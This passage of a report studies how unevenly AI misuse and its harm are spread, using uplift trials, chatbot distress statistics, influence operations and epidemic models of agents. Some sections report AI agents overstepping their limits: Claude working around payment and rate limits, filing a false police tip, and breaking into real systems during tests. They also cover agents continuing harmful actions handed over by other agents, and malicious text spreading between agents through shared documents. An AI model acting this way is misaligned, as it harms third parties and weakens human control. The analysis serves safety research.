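| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable design but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a design that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% from the original count. But it could be lower, because people with the wrong design might have been worse at the bench too.

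Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that mistakes by the AI models may explain part of the trial's low uplift. The 2026 models also handle poorly written requests much better. This should raise average uplift, and it may also narrow the gap between users, because the benefits depend less on a user's skill at asking questions.

The breakdown covers only people who had AI. In the control group, 14 of 76 succeeded at cloning, slightly more than in the AI group. Without the same breakdown for the controls, we can't tell how many AI users chose the wrong pieces because of the AI.

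### Biology problems on a computer

Uplift was much larger in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. Their tasks needed only a computer, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

That figure probably overstates the ratio of correct answers. The paper describes the interval as one for an odds ratio, and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% after statistical adjustment. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy from 5% to about 18%, or roughly 3.6 times as many correct answers, which is still a large effect.

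The study had 57 participants in two groups. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds did coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. The other ten, whose degrees were in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. They gave nearly 400 answers across six tests, with one or two participants answering each question. That is a fair amount of evidence about average accuracy on these questions, but any estimate of how much people differ is based on only ten people.

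Zhang and colleagues give results for each test, and uplift varied between tasks. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices averaged 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without, more than a fivefold increase. In a coding task about gene fragments, the averages were 0.778 and 0.167. On the long virology exercise that showed no clear uplift, people with AI averaged 0.534 and controls 0.582. The researchers suggest that the AI group had less to gain on this exercise because everyone received the scientific paper behind it. If they are right, uplift on a task can depend heavily on whether the user already has one key document.

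One of their charts also gives some information about differences between people, because it shows each group's mean score and, as a paler bar, the mean of its top half. The overall mean lies midway between the means of the two halves, so readers can work out the bottom half's mean too. In a group that averages 0.28, a top-half mean of 0.28 would mean that everyone scored the same, and a top-half mean of 0.56 would mean that everyone in the bottom half scored zero.

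The chart shows how much scores vary, but uplift could vary by more or less than that. The best performers with AI might also have been the best without it, or they might have had easier questions. The mean of the top half also can't reveal rare individuals, because it would hardly change if one participant in a hundred could do something extraordinary. Comparing the scores of the ten people who worked both with and without AI could give a rough idea of each one's uplift, although they answered different questions in the two conditions.

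Users' results may vary partly because some people are more willing than others to trust the AI. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 0.492 without human help, while novices using AI averaged 0.253. Someone who had copied that model's answers would have scored nearly twice the average. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. That makes it hard to predict who gets the most from a model, because a less knowledgeable person who copies everything could outperform a more careful one.

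### Developers and researchers

The most direct estimate of differences in uplift comes from ordinary software work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first studied experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made them 20% slower. It began a larger trial with newer tools that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider the new results unreliable.

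The main problem was that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do even some of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and couldn't reliably measure the time spent by developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) notes that the data are probably missing the most active AI users, who may be the people of most interest.

Becker and colleagues think that the refusals lowered the estimated average speed-up. The refusals probably also reduced the measured variation between developers. Suppose AI makes 90 developers 5% faster and ten enthusiasts 50% faster, for an average of 9.5%. If the ten enthusiasts refuse to join the trial, the measured average falls to 5% and the variation disappears. A misuse trial could lose its most capable AI users in the same way, and they may be the people who could do the most harm.

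*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), uses the trial's data to estimate how much the speed-up from AI varied. The average speed-up was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. Developers made their predictions before learning whether they could use AI on the task, so they couldn't have adjusted them to fit the result.

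Of these studies, TFD's analysis comes closest to reporting the dispersion of uplift. The 25% may be too high, because the highest of many uncertain estimates is often high partly by luck. But it could also be too low, since some of the missing enthusiasts might have gained more than anyone in the trial.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had the same task: to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model (training an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR gives a 95% confidence interval for that figure.

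The pilot measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one, not uplift over having no AI. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to stay away. Differences between participants are also easier to interpret because everyone gets the same task, so nobody can do better just by getting an easier one. The 1.8 figure compares two groups, so it doesn't show how evenly the speed-up was spread across participants.

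### Trials in system cards

The uplift trials closest to release decisions appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. These trials were rare in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one from Anthropic and none from the six other developers it covers.

In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's early trials found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

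Groups of this size can reveal a large difference between averages but are too small to estimate dispersion precisely, even if the developer publishes every score. Suppose ten people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 14 to 37 points.

In April 2026, Anthropic included two uplift trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, participants tried to write a virology protocol. *Section 2*, part of an unofficial summary of the card, reports that participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

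Oddly, people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the model it replaced. Opus 4.6 may really have been less helpful for this task, or its group may have contained a few weak participants. A reader can't tell which from the three averages without also knowing how much individual results varied and how many people took part.

The average number of critical failures also doesn't determine how many people would make none, and that share matters most if a single critical failure ruins the protocol. Suppose failures follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4.3, as they would if participants differed only by luck. About 1.4% of people would then make no critical failures. If participants' underlying failure rates varied as in a negative binomial model with k = 1, the share would be about 19% with the same mean. A trial of ten people would produce no protocol free of critical failures 87% of the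 time under the Poisson model and 12% of the time under the negative binomial, so a result of zero would favour the Poisson model without ruling out the other.

The second trial had participants plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The main result in its summary is that expert graders found no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. This describes the best plans rather than the average one, so it is more relevant to rare, severe harm. But a small trial can easily miss something rare. If none of ten people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of 100 succeed, it could be at most 3%.

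Anthropic used this result when it judged whether Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold called CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, another part of the unofficial summary, the threshold concerns whether a model can help even well-resourced teams of experts create new weapons more catastrophic than anything in the past. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't, citing the trial, the model's tendency to over-engineer its plans, and its difficulty in telling workable approaches from unworkable ones. The judgement didn't depend on average uplift reaching a particular number.

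In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities. It said the CB-2 conclusion was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced groups. Because such groups are a tiny part of any population of users, the average uplift among ordinary volunteers could be close to zero even if Anthropic is right.

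The table lists the main average from each study, along with what the researchers report about the variation or uncertainty around it.

| Study | Participants | Headline average | Reported alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Core tasks: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without. Typical task: ratio of 1.42 | Confidence intervals, progress by step, subgroup tests, range of AI use |
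| Rodriguez and colleagues | The 77 people in that trial's AI group | 12 of 77 succeeded at cloning | Number who failed at each stage |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | Confidence interval, mean for each test, mean of the top half |
| TFD | Developers in METR's second trial | 6% faster with AI | 12% on tasks where developers expected a large benefit, 25% for the developer who gained most |
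| METR | People using Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 | Confidence interval |
| Anthropic's virology trial, in *Section 2* | People using Mythos Preview or earlier models | 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 | No complete protocols |

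## How unevenly is harm spread across the users and uses of deployed AI?

No AI developer seems to have published enough data to estimate how much of the total harm comes from a few users, such as whether the top 1% cause half of it. Developers do publish how often some worrying conversations occur, and they describe some of the misuse they catch. In these reports, serious cases are rare and differ greatly in severity.

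It is hard to measure how unevenly harm is spread, partly because the share of users, the share of conversations and the share of harm can be very different. A thousand flagged conversations might come from a thousand people, or from twenty people who had fifty each. Either way, one conversation might do more damage than the other 999 combined. Each published figure gives only one or two of the three shares.

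### Users in distress

The clearest figures on users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of ChatGPT's weekly users, and the share of messages, that show possible signs of three problems.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
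| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Any rare event involves only a small share of people, so this table doesn't establish that harm is extremely concentrated, even though 0.07% of users send all the messages that suggest psychosis or mania. If a city has ten car accidents in a week, a tiny share of drivers account for all of them, even if everyone drives equally well. To know whether some users are at much higher risk than others, we'd have to know whether the same people send these messages week after week.

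Suppose the same million people use ChatGPT every week, and 0.07% of them, or 700, show signs of psychosis or mania in any one week. If the same 700 people show signs every week, only they are affected over a year, but if everyone has the same independent 0.07% chance each week, about 36,000 people are. The true number is probably well below 36,000, because these episodes often last for weeks, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the same users show signs in more than one week.

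Comparing users with messages doesn't show how evenly the harm is spread either. If the average user sends 70 messages a week, a million users send 70 million, of which 7,000 suggest psychosis or mania, an average of ten for each of the 700 users. All 700 might have sent about ten, or 630 might have sent one each and the other 70 might have sent 91 each, so that a tenth of the group accounted for 91% of the messages. For suicide, the comparison doesn't even give a reliable average, because OpenAI counted users only if they showed explicit signs of planning or intent, but also counted messages with implicit signs.

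False alarms are another problem, as OpenAI acknowledges. If 300 people in a million were really in crisis, a detection system that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else would flag 240 people correctly and about 500 incorrectly. The published rate would be 0.07%, more than twice the true rate of 0.03%, and about two-thirds of the flagged users would not be in crisis. These error rates are invented, but they show that even a small rate of false alarms can distort a figure this low.

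Even a perfect detector would measure distress rather than harm from AI. Some of the users it flagged would have been just as unwell without ChatGPT, and some may have got useful help from it. Harm depends on how ChatGPT responds to them, and OpenAI estimates that its latest update made undesirable responses 65% to 80% less common. Harm could therefore fall a lot even if the share of users in distress stayed the same.

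### Conversations that distort a user's judgement

Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring harm, but they count conversations instead of people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower someone, by which they mean leading that person to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

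Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out conversations where disempowerment was unlikely, such as purely technical work. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". When the researchers compared the results with human ratings, the screening step had kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of disempowerment, and over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. The second test is quite lenient because it counts rating a moderate case as severe as agreement, so the rates of severe cases could be quite inaccurate.

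The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief that government agents were stalking them. It appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret following the advice may never come back to say so.

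The 95% confidence interval for the 0.048% figure is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it doesn't show how the roughly 720 cases were divided among users. For privacy reasons, the researchers could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether one person appeared several times. If many people did, the interval is too narrow, because the standard formula treats conversations as independent.

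A conversation is an awkward unit of measurement. Some severe cases ran to hundreds of exchanges but counted as one conversation, while someone who asked for the same reassurance in ten separate chats would count ten times.

The study does offer evidence that risk is uneven across uses. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were flagged as having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

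Risk also seems to differ between people. Flagged conversations were more common when the user seemed vulnerable, was attached to Claude, depended on it, or treated it as an authority. This is better evidence of differences between users than anything in OpenAI's table, because chance alone wouldn't produce this pattern. But the same model judged both the user's state and the potential for harm from the same transcript. A transcript that looked alarming on one measure may have been rated higher on the other, which would exaggerate the link.

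User complaints would be a poor substitute for these classifiers. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Most people who acted on a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended.

### Influence campaigns

Sharma and colleagues left out conversations in which the user had malicious intent. The main sources on deliberate misuse are developers' threat reports, which are collections of cases rather than surveys. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, describes particular scams and influence operations. Readers can learn how a given group used ChatGPT, but can't calculate what share of users, or of harmful users, the group represents.

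The cases show how much outcomes vary. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). After a Polish news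 site covered it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. They had more success with articles, placing nearly 100 under seven fake names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. At least 21 appeared in the UK-based Middle East Monitor.

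OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which reflects how far their messages travel. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the ratings for both campaigns. Earlier ratings come from Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) and SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, which covers a campaign that OpenAI traced to China.

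| Operation | When OpenAI reported it | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|
| Five operations from China, Iran, Israel and Russia | May 2024 | 2 or lower |
| Posts against American data centres, from China | June 2026 | 1 |
| Iranian social media comments | October 2026 | 2 |
| Iranian articles | October 2026 | 4 |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | October 2026 | 5 |

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and the Russian campaign was the first to reach Category 5. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a company that studies online influence, also concludes that the AI-enabled operations documented so far have had limited success in reaching real audiences. In August 2026, OpenAI described another Russian campaign that seemed to have reached relatively small audiences, even though it had built a website of copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index flattering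 to Russia.

One in 30 is the closest figure in these reports to a measure of concentration, but it covers only reach, and only among the operations OpenAI found. The ratings are also ranks, and a Category 4 operation doesn't do twice the harm of a Category 2 one, so nobody can add them up to calculate the Russian campaign's share of the total harm. Wider reach may not mean more harm either, since a false story that reaches a member of parliament may change nobody's mind, while one that stays in a small online group might lead somebody to violence.

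Results vary within operations as well as between them. The Iranian group's articles and comments differ by two categories, though the same people produced both. A Russian-linked operation that ran a fake news brand called Newstop Africa had 63,300 views on its most popular TikTok video and 87 on its least popular (OpenAI, 2025). If a few uses account for most of an operation's reach, a measure of dispersion across users would miss much of the variation.

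The campaign with the higher rating may not be the one that AI helped more. Bot Mutiny reports that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to make campaign material. The fake email in Peru might have worked just as well without AI. The Iranian articles, though rated lower, may owe more to AI. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the group write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets to publish its work, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. A ranking of users by total harm could therefore be quite different from a ranking by the harm that AI adds.

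### Actions that nobody asked for

AI systems can also cause harm that their users didn't intend, especially when they act on websites by themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, working around restrictions on data that required payment or a token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged that all the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

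In one of these incidents, the same action could have caused minimal or serious harm, depending mostly on someone else's spam filter. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved homicide, it used the tip form to claim that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Had it been more plausible, detectives might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person.

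Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four others from its cybersecurity tests, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic found the four. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further incident of similar severity.

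Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, a rate more than 2,500 times lower. The second figure comes from a wider search, but many of the added transcripts involved no internet access, so this kind of incident couldn't have happened in them. Adding harmless uses to the denominator makes the harm look rarer and more concentrated, even though the harm itself hasn't changed.

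All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The harm was therefore concentrated in one faulty setup rather than in a few unusually dangerous users. A search for risky accounts would have found nothing, but fixing the setup would deal with all four incidents.

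All of these cases came from the company's own testing or internal use, not from ordinary customers, and in the cybersecurity tests the company had removed safeguards that released models have. The incidents show that AI systems can do such things, but the rates can't be applied to public use.

### Harms that go undetected

Severe harms are usually easier to notice than minor ones. A hospital that loses its network will report it, whereas someone who gets a slightly more convincing scam email may just delete it. Reporters then choose the most striking cases, which skews news coverage further toward severe harms.

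A small share of harmful uses can cause much of the harm. Suppose that 990 harmful uses cause 1 unit of harm each and ten cause 100 units each. The worst 1% of harmful uses then cause about half of the harm.

| | Minor cases found | Major cases found | Share of recorded harm from major cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case found | 990 | 10 | 50% |
| Severe harm is easier to notice | 20 (2%) | 8 (80%) | 98% |
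| Skilled attackers are better at hiding | 495 (50%) | 1 (10%) | 17% |

In the second row, harm appears from the records to come almost entirely from major cases. In the third row, the records miss most of the concentration because the people who do the most damage are the best at avoiding detection. Real misuse could follow either pattern, and the mix probably differs between spam comments and cyberattacks, for example.

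Linvill thinks the operators of the Russian campaign were caught partly because they wrote internal reports with ChatGPT. A more careful group that wrote its reports elsewhere might have run the same campaign without appearing in OpenAI's data. The reports were also unreliable evidence of harm, because the operators took credit for events they'd had nothing to do with.

Developers also see only what happens on their own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that attackers increasingly use several AI models. If a group splits its work across three companies' models, it looks like a small user to each company, and even any one company's complete records would understate the harm it causes.

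Epidemiologists who estimate superspreading tend to miss the people who infected nobody. AI developers are more likely to overcount harmless users. They know roughly how many accounts they have, so they can easily count those with no detected harm, but that count wrongly includes users whose harm went unnoticed. This makes harm look more concentrated than it is.

Developers could still learn more from data they already hold. OpenAI can evidently connect flagged messages to accounts, since it reports a share of users. It could count the weeks in a year in which each account is flagged, which would show whether distress or misuse recurs in the same accounts. Estimating each account's share of harm would be much harder, because someone would have to find out what happened after the conversations ended, usually to people who never used the AI.

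## Does harm from AI spread from one use to the next?

The epidemic argument works because infections cause other infections. Asking a chatbot how to break into a computer network doesn't cause anyone else to ask the same thing, so a reproduction number doesn't apply to most misuse of AI. But some harms that involve AI spread, either between AI agents that exchange files or between computers that become infected with the same malicious program.

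### Ordinary use and the branching process

A branching process assumes that every case after the first was caused by one identifiable earlier case. Suppose a hundred people in one month ask a chatbot to help them write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords. One of them has debts, another works for a criminal gang, and a third read about phishing in the news. None of their requests caused another, so a branching process doesn't describe them.

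The model also assumes that cases produce new cases, so the number next month depends on the number this month. For ordinary misuse, next month's number depends instead on how many people have access to the AI, how many of them mean harm, and how much misuse the safeguards prevent. A disease would die out if all its cases were removed on one day, but if the developer banned all hundred phishers on the last day of the month, a similar number would probably turn up the next month.

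Finally, a branching process assumes that the number of new cases each case produces is an independent draw from one distribution. Users of the same AI model aren't fully independent, since a gap in its safeguards opens for all of them at once, and their behaviour changes whenever the developer releases a new model. The lack of contagion rules out the method, but these problems alone wouldn't, since epidemiologists use branching processes for outbreaks in which independence holds only roughly.

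One could argue that R exists for ordinary misuse and equals zero. Every "outbreak" would then be a single case, so k would have no variation to describe.

Several conclusions of the epidemic argument therefore don't apply to AI. For example, unequal spread makes a disease more likely to die out, but unequal harm from AI has no such benefit. In deployment B, the ten harmful users do the same damage no matter how harmless the other 990 are.

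Ordinary AI misuse also has no threshold at R = 1. If health authorities lower R from 1.2 to 0.9, a cut of a quarter, they turn a growing epidemic into one that ends by itself, but if a developer cuts ordinary misuse by a quarter, harm falls by about a quarter and the rest continues. Similarly, keeping out one infected traveller when R is 0.5 prevents two cases on average, while stopping one phisher prevents only the harm that phisher would have done.

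There is still a case for targeting the worst offenders, but it is weaker than it would be for a contagious disease. If 10% of misusers cause 80% of the harm, stopping them removes that 80% whether or not harm spreads. But the remaining 20% won't then die out, as the remaining cases of a disease might.

### Spread between AI agents

Malicious text can spread from one AI agent to another. Many agents now keep a memory between tasks and write documents that other people's agents later read, so an agent that reads malicious text in a document can store it in memory and later copy it into a new document that another agent reads.

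*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a September 2026 simulation of this process. Each simulated person had an AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants couldn't contact one another, but their users asked them to read and write shared documents. The researchers planted malicious content in three documents and recorded which assistants picked it up. They tested four AI models, each in three different groups of 30 assistants, for 12 runs in total.

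The content reached at least 60% of the assistants in every run. It infected 318 assistants across all runs. Of these, 53% infected no others, and the top 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Assistants infected near the end had little time to infect others, so the researchers also analyzed just those infected by step 30, about 20 steps before the runs ended. In this group, 43% infected no others, and the top 20% caused 62% of infections.

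Chance alone would produce some of this inequality. About 32 of the 318 infected assistants had the content at the start, and each of the others caught it from at most one parent, so the average infected assistant passed it to at most about 0.9 others over a whole run. If all of them had been equally infectious, a Poisson distribution with that mean would leave 41% infecting nobody and give the top 20% about 53% of the transmissions. The observed distribution is more unequal, with 53% infecting nobody and the top 20% causing 69% of the transmissions.

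The researchers also estimated R and k for each model.

| Model | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| All four | 1.66 | not given | 0.79 |

R started above 1 for every model, then fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Each early estimate comes from only 19 to 30 assistants in three runs. One assistant running Kimi-K2.6 infected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would be about 1.4 instead of 2.12. The researchers had to infer who infected whom from the order in which assistants read documents. In 23 of the 24 links they could check, the document contained the malicious content.

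The four models worked in the same three groups, with the same people sharing documents, yet k ranged from 0.37 to over 1,000. No assistant running Luna infected more than three others, and Luna's results varied no more than expected by chance. So an evaluator who found superspreading with one model couldn't assume that another model would show it too.

Unlike a disease, which can't restart once there are no active cases, a document can sit unread for weeks and then infect an assistant. The simulation therefore differed from a branching process in an important way. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and one chain of infections stalled for 23 steps before it resumed.

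This may explain why no outbreak died out. With R at 1.66 and k at 0.79, the standard formula gives a 64% chance that the chain from one infected assistant goes extinct. Each run had three starting documents, so all three chains should have died out in about a quarter of the runs (0.64³ is about 0.26), or roughly three of the 12. The estimates are rough, but this happened in none of the runs, so an evaluator who relied on the formula would have been too optimistic.

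The three assistants that infected the most others, with 19, 16 and 12 infections, each had more assistants reading their documents than any other assistant in the same run. Health authorities often can't identify superspreaders until afterwards, but a company could see in advance which of its agents have the most readers and check their documents first.

Ideas that spread among AI agents in a simulation may not spread widely in the real world. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that agents pass to one another in messages. If each contact convinces another agent with probability p, a convinced agent must make more than 1/p contacts for the idea to keep spreading, which means more than four contacts when p is 1/4. Some models resisted completely, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. The researchers also examined activity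 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any were very successful.

In some chains, agents also kept passing a message along long after the original ideology had faded from it. R can therefore stay above 1 while the harm per case falls. Multiplying the number of cases by a fixed harm would not account for that fall.

### Why R belongs to the deployment

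A developer might hope to measure R for a new model before release, as it measures average uplift. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, explain why that wouldn't work. In their epidemic model of collective failure, an agent occasionally starts to misbehave on its own, other agents that receive its work may adopt the same behaviour, and each misbehaving agent eventually corrects itself or is stopped by someone. When all the agents are alike, the model reduces to

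R0 = d × q,

where d is the number of times a misbehaving agent hands work to other agents before it recovers or someone isolates it, and q is the probability that an agent receiving the work adopts the behaviour.

Suppose two companies use the same model and q is 0.4 in both. In the first, each misbehaving agent hands work to two others, so R0 is 0.8 and every cascade ends by itself. In the second, each hands work to five, so R0 is 2 and a single failure can spread through the system. Wu and colleagues call R0 a "deployment parameter" because d depends on how customers connect their agents and how quickly they notice trouble, so nobody can measure R0 by testing one agent.

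Their own experiment concerns something close to q. They gave four models 20 scenarios each. On normal tasks, the models took harmful actions in 0–5% of cases. When a model took over a task from another agent that was about to do something harmful, it carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases. A model that rarely initiates harm may therefore still often carry out harm that another agent was about to cause.

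Wu and colleagues didn't observe a cascade. They used a modified model to write the bad examples and followed each for only one handoff, so they have no estimate of how often an agent that joins in would recruit another. Twenty normal tasks are also too few to measure a rare event, since a model that caused no harm in any of them could still have a true harm rate of nearly 14%.

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) measured how R changes with the network. They connected six copies of one model, Grok 4.3, gave one copy a false claim, and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it.

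| Links per agent | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted the claim | Average number of neighbours that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 1.667 |

The model was equally susceptible to the claim in all three networks, but adding links moved the average from below 1 to above it. This was a small experiment with one model, and an average above 1 didn't mean that most agents adopted the claim. In the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the share of other agents that adopted it was 20% when each agent had two links and 33% when each had either four or five.

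More links don't always raise R, either. Niu and colleagues prove that if agents have a fixed amount of communication to divide among their neighbours, and are otherwise alike, the number of links doesn't change the threshold, so ten weak contacts have the same effect as two strong ones. A company that wanted to know its R would have to measure how much its agents communicate, because counting their connections could mislead it.

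Even a large group of misbehaving agents may not be evidence of contagion. Wu and colleagues discuss an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted about 1,200 participants on an unauthorised message board and about 700 agents that joined the attack. Some agents may have recruited others, but agents may also have found the board independently or through something their tasks had in common. In that case, removing the earliest agents wouldn't have kept the later ones away.

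### From spreading harm to a risk estimate

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. Its author may need AI only once, to write it. The damage then spreads without any further use of AI, and each case in the outbreak is an infected computer rather than a user.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, estimate the risk from worms that destroy or encrypt data. They consider an improvement in AI that would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write an "elite exploit" with three months of full-time work. An elite exploit is code that takes control of widely used software and spreads without the victim clicking on anything.

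Halstead and Righetti's model has three main quantities. Capability is the probability that a class of attackers could launch such a worm within a year, and willingness is the probability that at least one attacker in that class would want to. Multiplying the two gives the probability of an attack from that class. They do this for five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states, and then calculate the probability that at least one class attacks. The third quantity, damages, is the economic cost of an attack.

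If there are two classes, one with a 10% chance of attacking and the other with a 20% chance, the chance that neither attacks is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the chance of an attack is 28%. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected damage is $2.8 billion a year. The researchers find AI's contribution by calculating the expected damage with and without the improvement in AI and taking the difference.

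This calculation counts all spread within the damages term, which is also the hardest to estimate, and does not include R. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, before a researcher found a way to switch it off. The number of infected computers was doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. At that pace, it would have reached 737,000 two hours later and 78 million ten hours later.

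Halstead and Righetti consider that projection too high, because defenders would have disconnected their machines and the worm would have begun to run out of vulnerable ones. But the projection helps explain why they expect a heavy tail, in which the largest attacks account for most of the expected harm. When an outbreak doubles every hour or so, stopping it slightly later greatly increases the damage. They estimate the damage at $1–4 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya, another worm from the same year, and use a range of $1 billion to $150 billion for a future attack.

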